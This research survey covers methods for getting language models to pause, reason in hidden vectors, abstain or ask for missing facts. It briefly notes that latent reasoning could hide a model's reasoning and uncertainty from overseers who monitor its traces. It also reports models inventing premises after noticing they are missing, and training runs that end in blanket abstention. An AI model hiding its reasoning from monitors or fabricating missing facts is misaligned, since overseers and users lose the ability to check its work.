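Galashov and colleagues fine-tuned Google's small open model Gemma 3 4B on web text and measured its perplexity on new text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

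| Training method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No pauses | 10.67 |
| Three ordinary pauses per token | 10.36 |
| One pause per token, new loss | 10.35 |
| Three pauses per token, new loss | 10.13 |

The improvement over ordinary pauses is about 2%, and three repeated runs gave almost identical results. In a separate test on an older Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, training with the new loss took a third of the data to match the model without pauses, and less than two-thirds to beat ordinary pauses. Perplexity became much worse when a program cut the model off early at random, which suggests that the benefit comes from letting the model choose when to answer.

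The effect on question answering was less consistent. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy was 49.2% without pauses, 52.7% with ordinary pauses and 54.0% with the new loss. On GSM8K the figures were 47.6%, 53.2% and 53.9%, so most of that gain came from adding pauses rather than from the new loss. On HellaSwag, the new loss raised accuracy from 24.7% to 27.9%, but random guessing would score 25% because each question has four options.

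These gains came from fine-tuning a finished model, which had worked poorly for Goyal and colleagues. Galashov and colleagues think it may have worked for them because they put pauses after every token and gave the first, second and third pause distinct identities. *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (2026), a theoretical analysis, also finds that placement matters. It supports putting pauses at the boundaries between reasoning steps. According to the analysis, dense pauses in unnatural places may only copy the text before them. The Gemma results suggest that dense placement can still work.

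The model used few pauses after fragments such as "didn" and "according", where the next token is nearly certain, and many after plural nouns such as "students" and "patients", where a sentence can continue in many ways. In one sample it paused for a long time after "traditional" but did not slow down for a string of digits. The pauses seem to reflect uncertainty about how a sentence will continue more than uncertainty about facts. Invented dates and doses are often strings of digits, so a user who wanted warnings about fabrication would want pauses there.

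The don't-know output is only moderately reliable even as a guide to when more computation will help. Its correlation with the improvement from waiting one more step was 0.38 at the first step, 0.16 at the second and 0.27 at the third, where 1 would mean perfect agreement in ranking. The experiments covered only Gemma models with up to 4 billion parameters.

### Reasoning without words

Latent reasoning lets a model work through intermediate steps without writing any words. Normally a transformer turns its final vector, called the hidden state, into one token, then turns that token back into a vector for the next step. This conversion discards whatever the hidden state held about other possible tokens. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called Coconut in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Coconut skips the conversion and uses the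 hidden state directly as the next input. They call these vectors continuous thoughts.

They started with GPT-2, a small, early language model, and trained it on problems with written solutions. They replaced the written steps with continuous thoughts one at a time, starting with the first, until no written steps remained. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K and two sets of artificial logic puzzles.

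| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Pause tokens with the same staged training | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |

Coconut did much better than written reasoning on ProsQA, which requires a search through chains of made-up categories, but worse on arithmetic. Hao and colleagues argue that a continuous thought can represent several possible next steps at once. In one puzzle, the model's most probable category after the first thought was "lempus", at 0.33. After the second thought it was "rorpus", at 0.87, which lies on a different branch, so the first thought had not locked the model into "lempus".

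This resembles the undecided state that Saito wants, but it has a different purpose. In Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*, Shibo Hao says that a model can "maintain these uncertainties in your thoughts, and then finally answer very confidently", so the user would see only the confident answer.

Later experiments cast doubt on whether Coconut searches in this way. When Hao and colleagues trained a model in the same stages with pause tokens, which don't pass a hidden state from one step to the next, it did almost as well as Coconut on ProsQA. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pause-token version also reproduces the pattern that looked like a search. It also reports that removing the continuous thoughts from a trained Coconut model lowered accuracy on the logic puzzles only from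 98.0% to 97.8%, but lowered accuracy on arithmetic from 35.7% to 7.7%, so the thoughts do contribute to some tasks.

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) traced the logic result to a shortcut. Their fine-tuned models favoured the final answer from the first thought onwards, with no sign of working through the steps. But small models they trained from scratch on the puzzles kept some probability on the alternatives, and a two-layer version's score fell from 94.5% to 13.8% without its continuous thoughts.

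They also tested a method that feeds an ordinary model a weighted blend of tokens instead of a single token. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, processed the blend almost exactly as it would have the most likely token alone. Where it was undecided between tokens, they were often punctuation marks or prepositions. In another model, the tendency to collapse a blend into one token grew steadily during pretraining. This somewhat supports the claim that standard training makes models commit early, and it suggests that adding an undecided state to an already trained model will be hard.

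The evidence is mixed. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) reports that, under a different training method, latent steps spread over an average of three or four reasoning paths in arithmetic problems. But this result describes what the latent steps contain, and Aswal and colleagues show that such patterns can appear even when they have little effect on the answer.

*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for Coconut's mixed results. It describes a trade-off in which low certainty helps a model explore options and high certainty helps it calculate exactly. A model that is still undecided between 12 and 15 halfway through a sum has no definite number to use in the next step. Adding latent steps doesn't necessarily help. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), Coconut scored 32.65% on arithmetic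 with both 6 and 21 latent steps, but lost much of its speed advantage with 21.

Newer methods have narrowed the gap with written reasoning. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) reports 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning at 3.9 times the speed. CODI, an earlier method that compresses written reasoning into latent steps, reached 94% at twice the speed in the same test. These efficiency gains don't show that the models are better at leaving a question open.

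### Deciding when to stop looping

Coconut uses a fixed number of continuous thoughts, but a model from Tom Goldstein's team at the University of Maryland, also described in Quanta Magazine, can vary how much computation it does. It has eight layers and can repeat the middle four as many times as necessary, an approach called recurrent depth. It stops repeating them when the vectors change little from one pass to the next. The model took about 3.5 more passes on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics, although the team had not specifically trained it to do so.

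A stable vector shows only that further passes won't change the result. The vector could be just as stable when the model has the wrong birthday.

OpenAI's Astra, a leading commercial model, may already use recurrent depth. The Information reported this in September 2026, citing an anonymous source, as Hashim (2026) recounts in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't deny the report, but said the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim takes this to mean that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

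Safety researchers worry about this approach because they monitor models by reading their reasoning traces. It could also hide a model's uncertainty. In the ladder problem, only the trace of s1.1 32B showed that the model had detected the missing length. If the model had reasoned in hidden vectors instead, a developer would have seen only its answer, option B.

### Why more computation doesn't replace a missing fact

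The loss in *Catch Your Breath* doesn't train a model to pause when it lacks a fact. Suppose the model's best guess for the dog's dose has a 20% chance of being right. Without the dog's weight, the chance is still 20% after one or two pauses. Pausing scores the same as answering immediately, so training doesn't raise the don't-know probability. Galashov and colleagues also tried multiplying accuracy by 0.99 for each extra step to discourage delay. Under that rule, pausing scores slightly lower, so training favors answering immediately. The don't-know output can therefore be least likely when a person would say "I don't know". Galashov and colleagues attribute the uncertainty it expresses to unfinished computation, not to gaps in knowledge.

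Extra computation could still help indirectly, if it let the model detect that the weight is missing and output a request for it. The experiments with pause tokens and Coconut don't test this, because they use ordinary text and problems that have answers.

The token that Cohen and colleagues added is closer to abstention. Training moves probability to it whenever the model's top choice is wrong, whether the error comes from an obscure date or a missing premise. A program could display the token as "I don't know" or use it to trigger a search. But the token doesn't identify what is missing, so the dog owner would not know to provide the dog's weight.

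A designer could combine the two approaches by replacing the forced answer at the last step with an option to abstain that is worth, say, 0.5. The model would still answer at the last step of the three-step example, where its accuracy is 0.6, but it would abstain on the dog question, where its accuracy is 0.2. Training that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error sets the same threshold. Applied to single tokens, though, the rule would also stop the model after "students" whenever no next word had a 50% chance, even if a dozen words would have been fine. To work partway through an answer, the threshold would have to apply to whole claims, such as "the dose is 50 mg".

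## The case for training existing models to stop partway

Any language model can already write "I don't know" or "unsure from here". On this view, models seldom do so because training rewards them for answering, and changing the reward would fix this without a special token or a new kind of reasoning state.

### The confidence threshold

Mohamadi and colleagues call their method Reinforced Hesitation. During reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model earns 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for an error. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − λ(1 − p), so answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(1 + λ) > λ, and therefore

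p > λ/(1 + λ)

The number on the right is the confidence threshold. Answering is worth more than abstaining when the probability of being correct is above this threshold. The table also shows the expected value of an answer with an 80% chance of being correct.

| Penalty (λ) | Confidence threshold | Expected reward at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 83% | −0.2 |
| 10 | 91% | −1.2 |
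| 100 | 99% | −19.2 |

Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a penalty of 1 for wrong answers in homework help and 100 in medical diagnosis. C. K. Chow published a version of the rule, which is to answer only above a confidence threshold, for pattern recognition in 1970. Developers can also set the threshold by rewarding abstention. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) fixes the penalty at 1 and varies the reward for "I don't know". If that reward is a, the threshold is (1 + a)/2, so a reward of 0.5 gives 75%, the same as a penalty of 3 with no reward for abstaining.

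### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Telling a finished model the penalty for an error would take fewer resources than training it further. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this with 11 leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on grade-school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. In the prompt, they allowed "I don't know" as an answer, stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 for an error, and told the model to maximise its expected reward.

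The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and answered more than 10% of questions incorrectly. On the 1,273 medical questions, no model abstained at any penalty. A model that answers everything and is right 95% of the time averages −4.05 points per question at a penalty of 100, so it would score better by never answering. The science questions were a partial exception. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of them with no penalty and on 20.8% at a penalty of 100.

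In one mathematics problem, a man earns 30% more than a woman and his salary rises by 40%, while hers is described only as rising "simultaneously". DeepSeek-V3 wrote that this was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest reply, given a penalty of 5 for a wrong answer. It then answered 99,076.92, which the test marked as wrong. The answer key may be at fault, since that is the combined salary if both rose by 40%, but the model still went against its own assessment of the risk.

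A model that rarely abstains may be ignoring the penalty for wrong answers, or it may be overconfident. If it wrongly believes it is 99.9% sure, it should answer even at a penalty of 100. To separate these explanations, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) gave 12 versions of small open models a candidate answer, the probability that it was right and a threshold, then asked them whether to give the answer or abstain. On Moon's scale, where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly, the models averaged 0.037. They barely applied the rule even when they didn't have to judge their own knowledge.

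The prompt's wording had a much larger effect. When Moon added a line telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", abstention at a 75% threshold rose from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Larger models may respond better to the threshold. Moon notes that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as it rose, although at 75% and 90% they still scored below a model that never answers.

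### Training with the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one puzzle, Eurydice says that Victoria is both a knight and a knave. This is impossible, so Eurydice is a knave. Victoria says that Eurydice is not a knave, so Victoria is a knave too. Each puzzle has five to seven inhabitants, and about a third are hard ones with nested conditions.

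They trained a separate model for each penalty on 80,000 puzzles. With no penalty, the model answered almost every puzzle and was wrong about 15% of the time. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, errors fell below 2%. The model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained on about 60% of hard puzzles and 10% of easy ones, although nothing in the prompt indicated which were hard. This is good evidence that training with this reward can make a model abstain selectively.

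They later repeated the experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. The table gives percentages of problems, some calculated from the reported rates.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | near 0 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | about 6 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half of the errors and reduced right answers by only one percentage point. Raising the penalty to 10 removed another 3.5 points of errors but lowered right answers by about 25 points, which may be worthwhile for a medical question but not for homework. The pattern was similar on medical exam questions, and the effect carried over to a medical test that the models had not trained on.

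### When training ends in silence

The puzzle model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on every puzzle, even though a model of this size could exceed the 95% threshold for answering on many of them. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the model trained with a penalty of 10 using a penalty of 20, it still averaged 0.559 points per puzzle. The model that always abstained scored 0, so its abstention was a failure of training and not a sensible response to the higher penalty.

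The failure follows from how this kind of training compares replies. The program samples several replies to one question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −1. If a group of eight contains six errors and two abstentions, the average is −0.75, so training makes the abstentions more likely. If it contains six right answers and two abstentions, the average is 0.75, so training makes the abstentions less likely. Under a binary reward, abstentions and errors score the same, so the model would learn nothing from the first group, as *TruthRL* (2025) points out in its case for the three-way reward.

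A model that is often wrong early in training produces many groups of errors and abstentions. *KARL* (2026) reports that these groups dominate what the model learns about abstaining, and that rewards of 1, 0 and −1 often lead it to abstain on every question. Once the model stops attempting questions, it produces no right answers for training to reinforce.

*Honesty Is a Race* describes this as a contest between improving accuracy and disappearing attempts to answer. At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, the model needed to be right about 75% of the time for answering to be worthwhile. It passed that level within 40 steps and kept answering. At four times the break-even penalty, it needed 90% accuracy but reached only 77% to 80% before it stopped answering.

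This suggests starting with a low penalty and raising it once the model has improved. The same work tested such a schedule on logical deduction, where the model could make an uncheckable claim for a guaranteed reward or attempt a proof that might fail. After a generous first phase, the model kept giving the honest verdict in at least 67% of the relevant cases. Models trained on the harsher terms from the start fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering. Models can also recover under a fixed penalty. The puzzle model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of easy puzzles at step 80, but on only 10% by step 300.

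*TIAR* (2026) instead varies the reward for abstaining with the difficulty of the question. The reward is 1 if all the model's other attempts fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. Attempting a question still earns a higher reward on average whenever the model succeeds more than 50% of the time. But the incentive is stronger on both sides of that threshold, so training more strongly encourages the model to keep attempting questions it usually gets right.

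### Passing abstained questions on

When a model abstains, the surrounding software can also try something else, such as another model. Mohamadi and colleagues queried their puzzle models in order from most to least cautious, with penalties of 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0, and returned the first answer. This method answered 88.1% of puzzles correctly, compared with 84% for the model trained without a penalty, and used an average of 2.2 queries.

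It also gave wrong answers to 11.5% of them. The last model in the cascade almost never abstains, so it brings back most of the errors the cautious models had avoided. On competition mathematics, leaving out the last model reduced errors from 10.0% to 6.9% and right answers from 90.0% to 88.5%, and left 4.6% of problems unanswered. That version fits the purpose of abstention better, since a person could take over the unanswered problems.

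A simpler approach is to ask the same model again, because random word choice can lead it to a different line of reasoning. The puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 solved 77.5% of puzzles on its first attempt and 92.5% within 64 attempts. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and the share of puzzles it neither solved nor declined rose from about 3% to 7%.

Both procedures are designed for questions that have an answer. If the dog owner's software submitted the question up to 64 times, a single careless reply would replace all the correct abstentions before it.

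### HALT

Reinforced Hesitation teaches a model to decline a whole question. It gives no credit for a solution that is correct up to the point where the model gets stuck. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest existing design to stopping mid-answer. HALT uses ordinary fine-tuning on example replies that depend on what the particular model can do.

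For each training question, the procedure is as follows:

1. The pretrained model sees four questions with answers as examples and then writes its own answer to the new question.
2. A program splits that answer into fragments, such as reasoning steps, lines of code or single facts.
3. A larger model, Llama3-405B, compares the fragments with a reference solution and finds the errors.
4. The program removes what is wrong, and the model trains on the edited answer.

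One of their mathematics problems concerns a triangle with a base of 8 and a height of 5, inside a rectangle with the same base and height. It asks what fraction of the rectangle's area the triangle occupies. Suppose the model writes these four steps:

1. The area of a triangle is ½ × base × height.
2. The triangle's area is ½ × 8 × 5 = 20 square units.
3. The rectangle's area is 8 × 5 = 40 square units.
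4. The fraction is 20 square units.

The fourth step is wrong, since the fraction is 20/40, or ½. The program keeps the first three steps, replaces the fourth with "Unsure from here", and uses the result as a training example. After many such examples, the fine-tuned model should stop at about the point where it would otherwise start to go wrong. It has to anticipate the error rather than notice it afterward, because the examples leave out the wrong step.

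Franzmeyer and colleagues measure an answer's correctness (the share of its fragments that are right) and its completeness (the number of right fragments divided by the number a full answer needs). If a full answer needs four fragments, the original answer scores 75% on both. The shortened answer is 100% correct and still 75% complete. The cut removed nothing useful, but the user still lacks the final answer.

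#### Independent facts and dependent steps

Most facts in a biography don't depend on each other. A wrong birth date for Saint Daniel the Stylite does not make the date of his death wrong, so HALT deletes the error and keeps the correct facts. Each step in a calculation relies on earlier ones, so for mathematics, medicine and code, HALT cuts everything from the first error onwards. For example, if a reply gives a dose of 5 mg/kg, invents a weight of 10 kg for the dog and tells the owner to give 50 mg, removing only the weight would leave the 50 mg unsupported.

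Under this treatment, the training examples include "Unsure from here" only when no facts remain. Otherwise, they leave out the doubtful facts without marking the omission, so readers can't tell whether a short biography is complete.

Many answers also fit neither pattern. A medical reply might contain two separate lines of reasoning, one of which remains sound after the other fails. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that a map of which fragments depend on which would handle such cases better, but they haven't built one.

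#### Results

The researchers tested four open models on biographies, competition mathematics, medical questions and introductory coding problems. To control how cautious a model became, they sampled five answers to each training question and chose one to edit based on its accuracy. Choosing a less accurate answer made the model more cautious, because the first error comes sooner and the model learns to stop sooner. They left out the two worst answers because training on those could bring both completeness and correctness close to zero.

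One Llama3-70B model, trained on all four subjects at the most cautious setting, averaged 87% correctness, compared with 51% after standard fine-tuning. It kept roughly half of the standard model's completeness (the paper gives both 53% and 51%). Elsewhere the paper gives average completeness as 25%. These figures are compatible if the standard model supplied a little under half of the fragments needed for a full answer. Users of the cautious model would then get about a quarter of a full answer, most of it right.

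The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two measures, so it is high only when both are high. The table compares F1 scores for Llama3-70B. One of the other methods trains the model either to answer in full or to abstain. Another cuts fragments from the end of each answer without checking them, so that its answers are about as short as HALT's.

| Method | Biographies | Mathematics | Medicine | Coding |
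|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Unchecked cuts | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Full answer or abstention | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| HALT | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

HALT beat the all-or-nothing method in every subject. This supports stopping partway, because a model that can only accept or decline a question discards good steps. HALT's scores were close to those of standard fine-tuning except on biographies. Its main effect is therefore to make answers more correct but less complete, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much an error harms the user.

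The evaluator model also makes errors. Franzmeyer and colleagues labelled 300 answers per subject by hand and found that it misjudged an average of 0.27 out of 9.58 fragments in biographies, 0.41 out of 5.26 in medicine, 0.63 out of 5.54 in mathematics and 1.14 out of 7.85 in coding. In mathematics, this means it often placed the first error a step too early or too late. Some training examples therefore stop before a correct step or include a wrong one, and the reported correctness is uncertain for the same reason.

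Another language model, used as a judge, rated a moderately cautious version of HALT above the base model in 66% of decided comparisons on biographies, but in only 42% to 45% on the other subjects. Later training on such preferences could make the model stop less often.

A variant of HALT keeps the doubtful fragments and marks them as uncertain. Franzmeyer and colleagues found that correctness was about as high as with ordinary HALT when they ignored the marked fragments, and that completeness was about the same as with standard fine-tuning when they counted them. This version seems better for someone who can check the work, such as a programmer who can run the code, because it leaves nothing out. For the dog owner, "50 mg (uncertain)" might be worse than no figure.

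#### Stopping without retraining the model

HALT changes the model, but a separate program can also stop an unchanged model partway. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to read the model's internal state after each token and estimate the chance that the final answer would be right. The program ends the attempt when the estimate falls below a threshold. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for an error and r for stopping, the best simple rule is to set the threshold at r. An r of 0.91 corresponds to a penalty of 10 in Reinforced Hesitation.

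A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got 43% of all olympiad mathematics problems right. When the program stopped 90% of its attempts, 91% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 75% for the best alternative method. Stopping attempts partway also saves computation.

The user gets none of the partial work, however, because the program withholds the unfinished attempt and passes the problem to a person or another model. The program may also stop an attempt that would have recovered. Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule is at least as good as a single later check, but the proof assumes that attempts that look bad don't recover before that check.

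### Rewards for stated confidence

Reinforced Hesitation and HALT require a separate model for each level of caution. Training one model with different penalties and stating the current penalty in the prompt has been less effective. When Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on competition mathematics, abstention rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 for separately trained models. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had even less success with random thresholds. Its model abstained too often even when the stated threshold was zero.

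Another option is for the model to state how confident it is, so that the user or a program can apply the threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, with the reward

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong

The squared terms are the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

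p² − (q − p)²

The second term is smallest when q equals p, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 0.7, the expected reward is 0.49 for stating 0.7 and 0.40 for claiming certainty. The first term increases with p, so the model also benefits from choosing the answer most likely to be right. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it.

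This reward is closely related to the penalty λ. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows how to build rewards for confidence by adding up abstention rewards over many thresholds. A stated confidence of 0.7 counts as answering at every threshold below 0.7 and abstaining at every threshold above it. A threshold t corresponds to a penalty of λ = t/(1 − t). Weighting each threshold by 2(1 − t) gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues use. One model can therefore be trained for every penalty at once, with none of them stated in its prompt.

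Damani and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with questions that require facts from two paragraphs. For some questions, they removed one or both paragraphs. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, where 0 is perfect.

| Trained on two-paragraph questions | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error |
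|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward that includes confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and only slightly reduced accuracy. On other subjects, the model's confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, though much less than after ordinary training. The model also sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers.

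Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a threshold will work well. A model that is right 62% of the time could report 62% confidence in every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but that number wouldn't help anyone separate its right answers from its wrong ones. On familiar questions, the trained model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

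Mohamadi and colleagues compared a model of this type with Reinforced Hesitation on competition mathematics. The two did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but Reinforced Hesitation did better when they did, especially when the penalty was high. The confidence reward gives thresholds above 90% only 1% of the total weight, which may partly explain the difference.

Later methods change what the model learns from. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning, which could help locate doubt within an answer. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the Brier score with a reward based on entropy. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases rewards on error tolerances. For a tolerance of 5%, for example, it finds the confidence cutoff that accepts as many answers in a batch as possible with at most 5% of the accepted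 answers wrong. It then rewards each answer according to where its confidence lies relative to that cutoff, and does the same for several other tolerances.

A confidence threshold that works for one set of questions may fail on another. Moon adjusted small models' confidence to match their accuracy on one trivia collection, then applied thresholds to a second. A 75% threshold scored worse than telling the models to answer or say "I abstain".

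### Small models and checkable answers

The main reinforcement-learning experiments here used models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. HALT used a model with 70 billion, but it dates from 2024. Larger models know more and may judge their own answers better, which would make a penalty more useful. They may also find more ways to earn the reward without becoming more reliable. Experiments on larger models are needed to tell whether the training would work better or worse on them.

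All of these methods also need a way to decide whether an answer is right. Answers to puzzles and math problems can be checked directly, and HALT uses reference solutions and Wikipedia articles. A business plan or a summary of a dispute has no reference answer. Open-ended tasks also pose another problem, because reinforcement learning can strengthen "I don't know" only if the model sometimes writes it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* ran into limits of this kind.

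The reward for abstaining is also crude, because Reinforced Hesitation gives 0 for "I don't know" whether the model lacks the skill to solve a puzzle or the user has left out a fact. On the dog question, a model trained this way could learn to stop, but it would not learn to ask the dog's weight unless asking had its own reward. A model trained with HALT could give the owner the rule of 5 mg per kilogram and then write "Unsure from here", but none of its training examples would teach it to say that the weight is missing.

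## Stopping to ask for missing information

Developers can also train a model to pause and ask for a missing fact, then finish its answer after getting a reply. The pause succeeds only if the final answer is right.

### GRIL

In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built GRIL (Grounded Reasoning via Interactive Reinforcement Learning), a training method based on this sequence. They first examined how ordinary models handle mathematics problems with a missing premise. A model would often write something like "we need to know" in the first half of its response, then "let us assume", and continue with an invented number. Over 47.7% of the tokens came after the first sign of doubt, which seems to be an average over three sets of problems with individual figures from 37% to 63%.

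Qiu and colleagues made incomplete training problems by using a program to remove one sentence containing a number from ordinary word problems. A language model then judged whether each altered problem was still solvable, and the program kept only those judged unsolvable. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of complete problems so that a model could not do well by always asking or by never asking.

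On each turn, the model either solves the problem or replies "insufficient information". It has up to four turns, and the training program responds according to the type of problem.

| Problem | If the model solves | If the model asks |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | The program calls the answer incorrect and tells the model to try again | The program supplies the missing sentence, and the model then solves the problem |
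| Complete | The model earns a reward if the answer is right | The program replies that nothing is missing and deducts 2 points |

For an incomplete problem, the reward has one part for asking and one for the final answer. If each part is worth one point before weighting, the total is

0.3 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.7 (if the final answer is right)

where n is the number of turns the model uses before it asks. A model that asks immediately and then solves the problem earns 1. If it makes one wrong attempt before asking, it earns 0.85, and if it asks immediately but then gets the answer wrong, it earns only 0.3.

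The reward decays with delay, measured in turns, so a model can speculate at length in its first turn without losing reward if it asks at the end of that turn. The decay still shortened responses in one comparison, from an average of 838 tokens to 472. Removing it lowered detection of missing premises from 93.6% to 89.4% but raised success from 61.7% to 65.9%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong decay makes the model give up too early on complex problems.

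The table shows results on 865 incomplete problems made from GSM8K. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved, followed by the percentage detected as incomplete. "Imitation" means fine-tuning on example dialogues.

| Model | Original | Added instruction | Imitation | GRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.8 / 4.6 | 21.0 / 45.7 | 31.6 / 64.6 | 61.6 / 90.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20.6 / 28.0 | 54.9 / 81.5 | 62.7 / 90.3 | 73.5 / 88.0 |
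| Qwen3-0.6B | 16.0 / 24.2 | 44.6 / 79.2 | 48.4 / 82.4 | 52.3 / 84.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.3 / 52.6 | 66.7 / 88.9 | 63.6 / 92.8 | 72.8 / 96.5 |

Training also improved Qwen2.5-1.5B's mathematics, which accounts for part of its rise from 1.8% to 61.6% of incomplete problems solved. Its accuracy on complete GSM8K problems rose from 52.0% to 69.7%, and in a separate test, its success rate after detecting a missing premise rose from 37.3% to 66.9%. With the new detection rate of 90.8% and the old success rate, it would have solved about 34% of the incomplete problems, so better detection explains a little over half of the gain.

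The trained Qwen2.5-1.5B rarely flagged complete problems as missing information. On an equal mixture of complete and incomplete problems, it flagged 86% of the incomplete ones, up from 42%, and 96% of its flags were correct, which implies that it flagged about 3.5% of the complete ones.

But GRIL doesn't show that the model can ask a useful question. The program supplies the missing sentence as soon as the model replies "insufficient information", even if the model hasn't identified what is missing. A dog owner who read only those words might reply with the dog's breed when the model needed a different fact. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real users may refuse, be unsure or give only part of the information. When they mixed irrelevant remarks into the replies, the trained Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 47.2% of problems, compared with 12.8% for the original model. This was still well below the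 trained model's success rate with clean replies.

### Why a simple instruction helped

Telling Qwen3-1.7B that the problem might be incomplete, and to check whether it was solvable before trying to solve it, raised its success rate from 41.3% to 66.7% with no training. GRIL reached 72.8%, so the instruction alone achieved about four-fifths of GRIL's improvement. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it achieved only about a third.

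This seems to conflict with the tests by Mohamadi and colleagues, in which leading models hardly ever abstained when told they would be penalized for errors, but the two prompts require different things. To respond to a penalty, a model has to estimate its chance of being wrong and compare that with a threshold, and Moon found that small models barely manage even the comparison. An instruction to check for a missing fact gives the model something specific to look for in the question. Mohamadi and colleagues also used complete questions from standard tests, so a model looking for a missing fact would have found none.

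The instruction might instead make a model abstain more often on all problems, which would look like an improvement on a test with only incomplete ones. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* provides some evidence against this. With a similar instruction, two larger models still answered about 99% of complete questions. Their accuracy on those questions fell by about three percentage points, perhaps because they were also instructed to use as few tokens as possible.

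### Deciding before solving

The same work is mainly about models that notice information is missing but answer anyway, as s1.1 32B did with the sliding ladder. The two models tested, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, detected the missing information in about half of the incomplete questions but abstained on only about a fifth. They still answered about six in ten of the questions where they had detected that information was missing.

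The proposed remedy, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. The model has to open its reasoning trace with a short block in which it lists what the question provides, checks whether this is enough, and gives the verdict "answerable" or "unanswerable". In one example, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, eats two slices, and the question is how many slices are left. The model notes that the total number of slices is missing and concludes that the question is unanswerable. It then has to end the trace immediately and tell the user why it can't answer.

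In training, the model first learns the format from 1,091 examples written by GPT-5.2, then goes through reinforcement learning on complete and incomplete problems, most of them mathematical. It earns one point for following the format, one for a reply that matches its verdict, and one for the right outcome, which is a correct answer to a complete question or abstention on an incomplete one. It loses a point for abstaining on a complete question. For failures only, an adjustment of up to 0.1 points favours shorter responses when the model has answered an incomplete question and longer ones when it has failed on a complete question.

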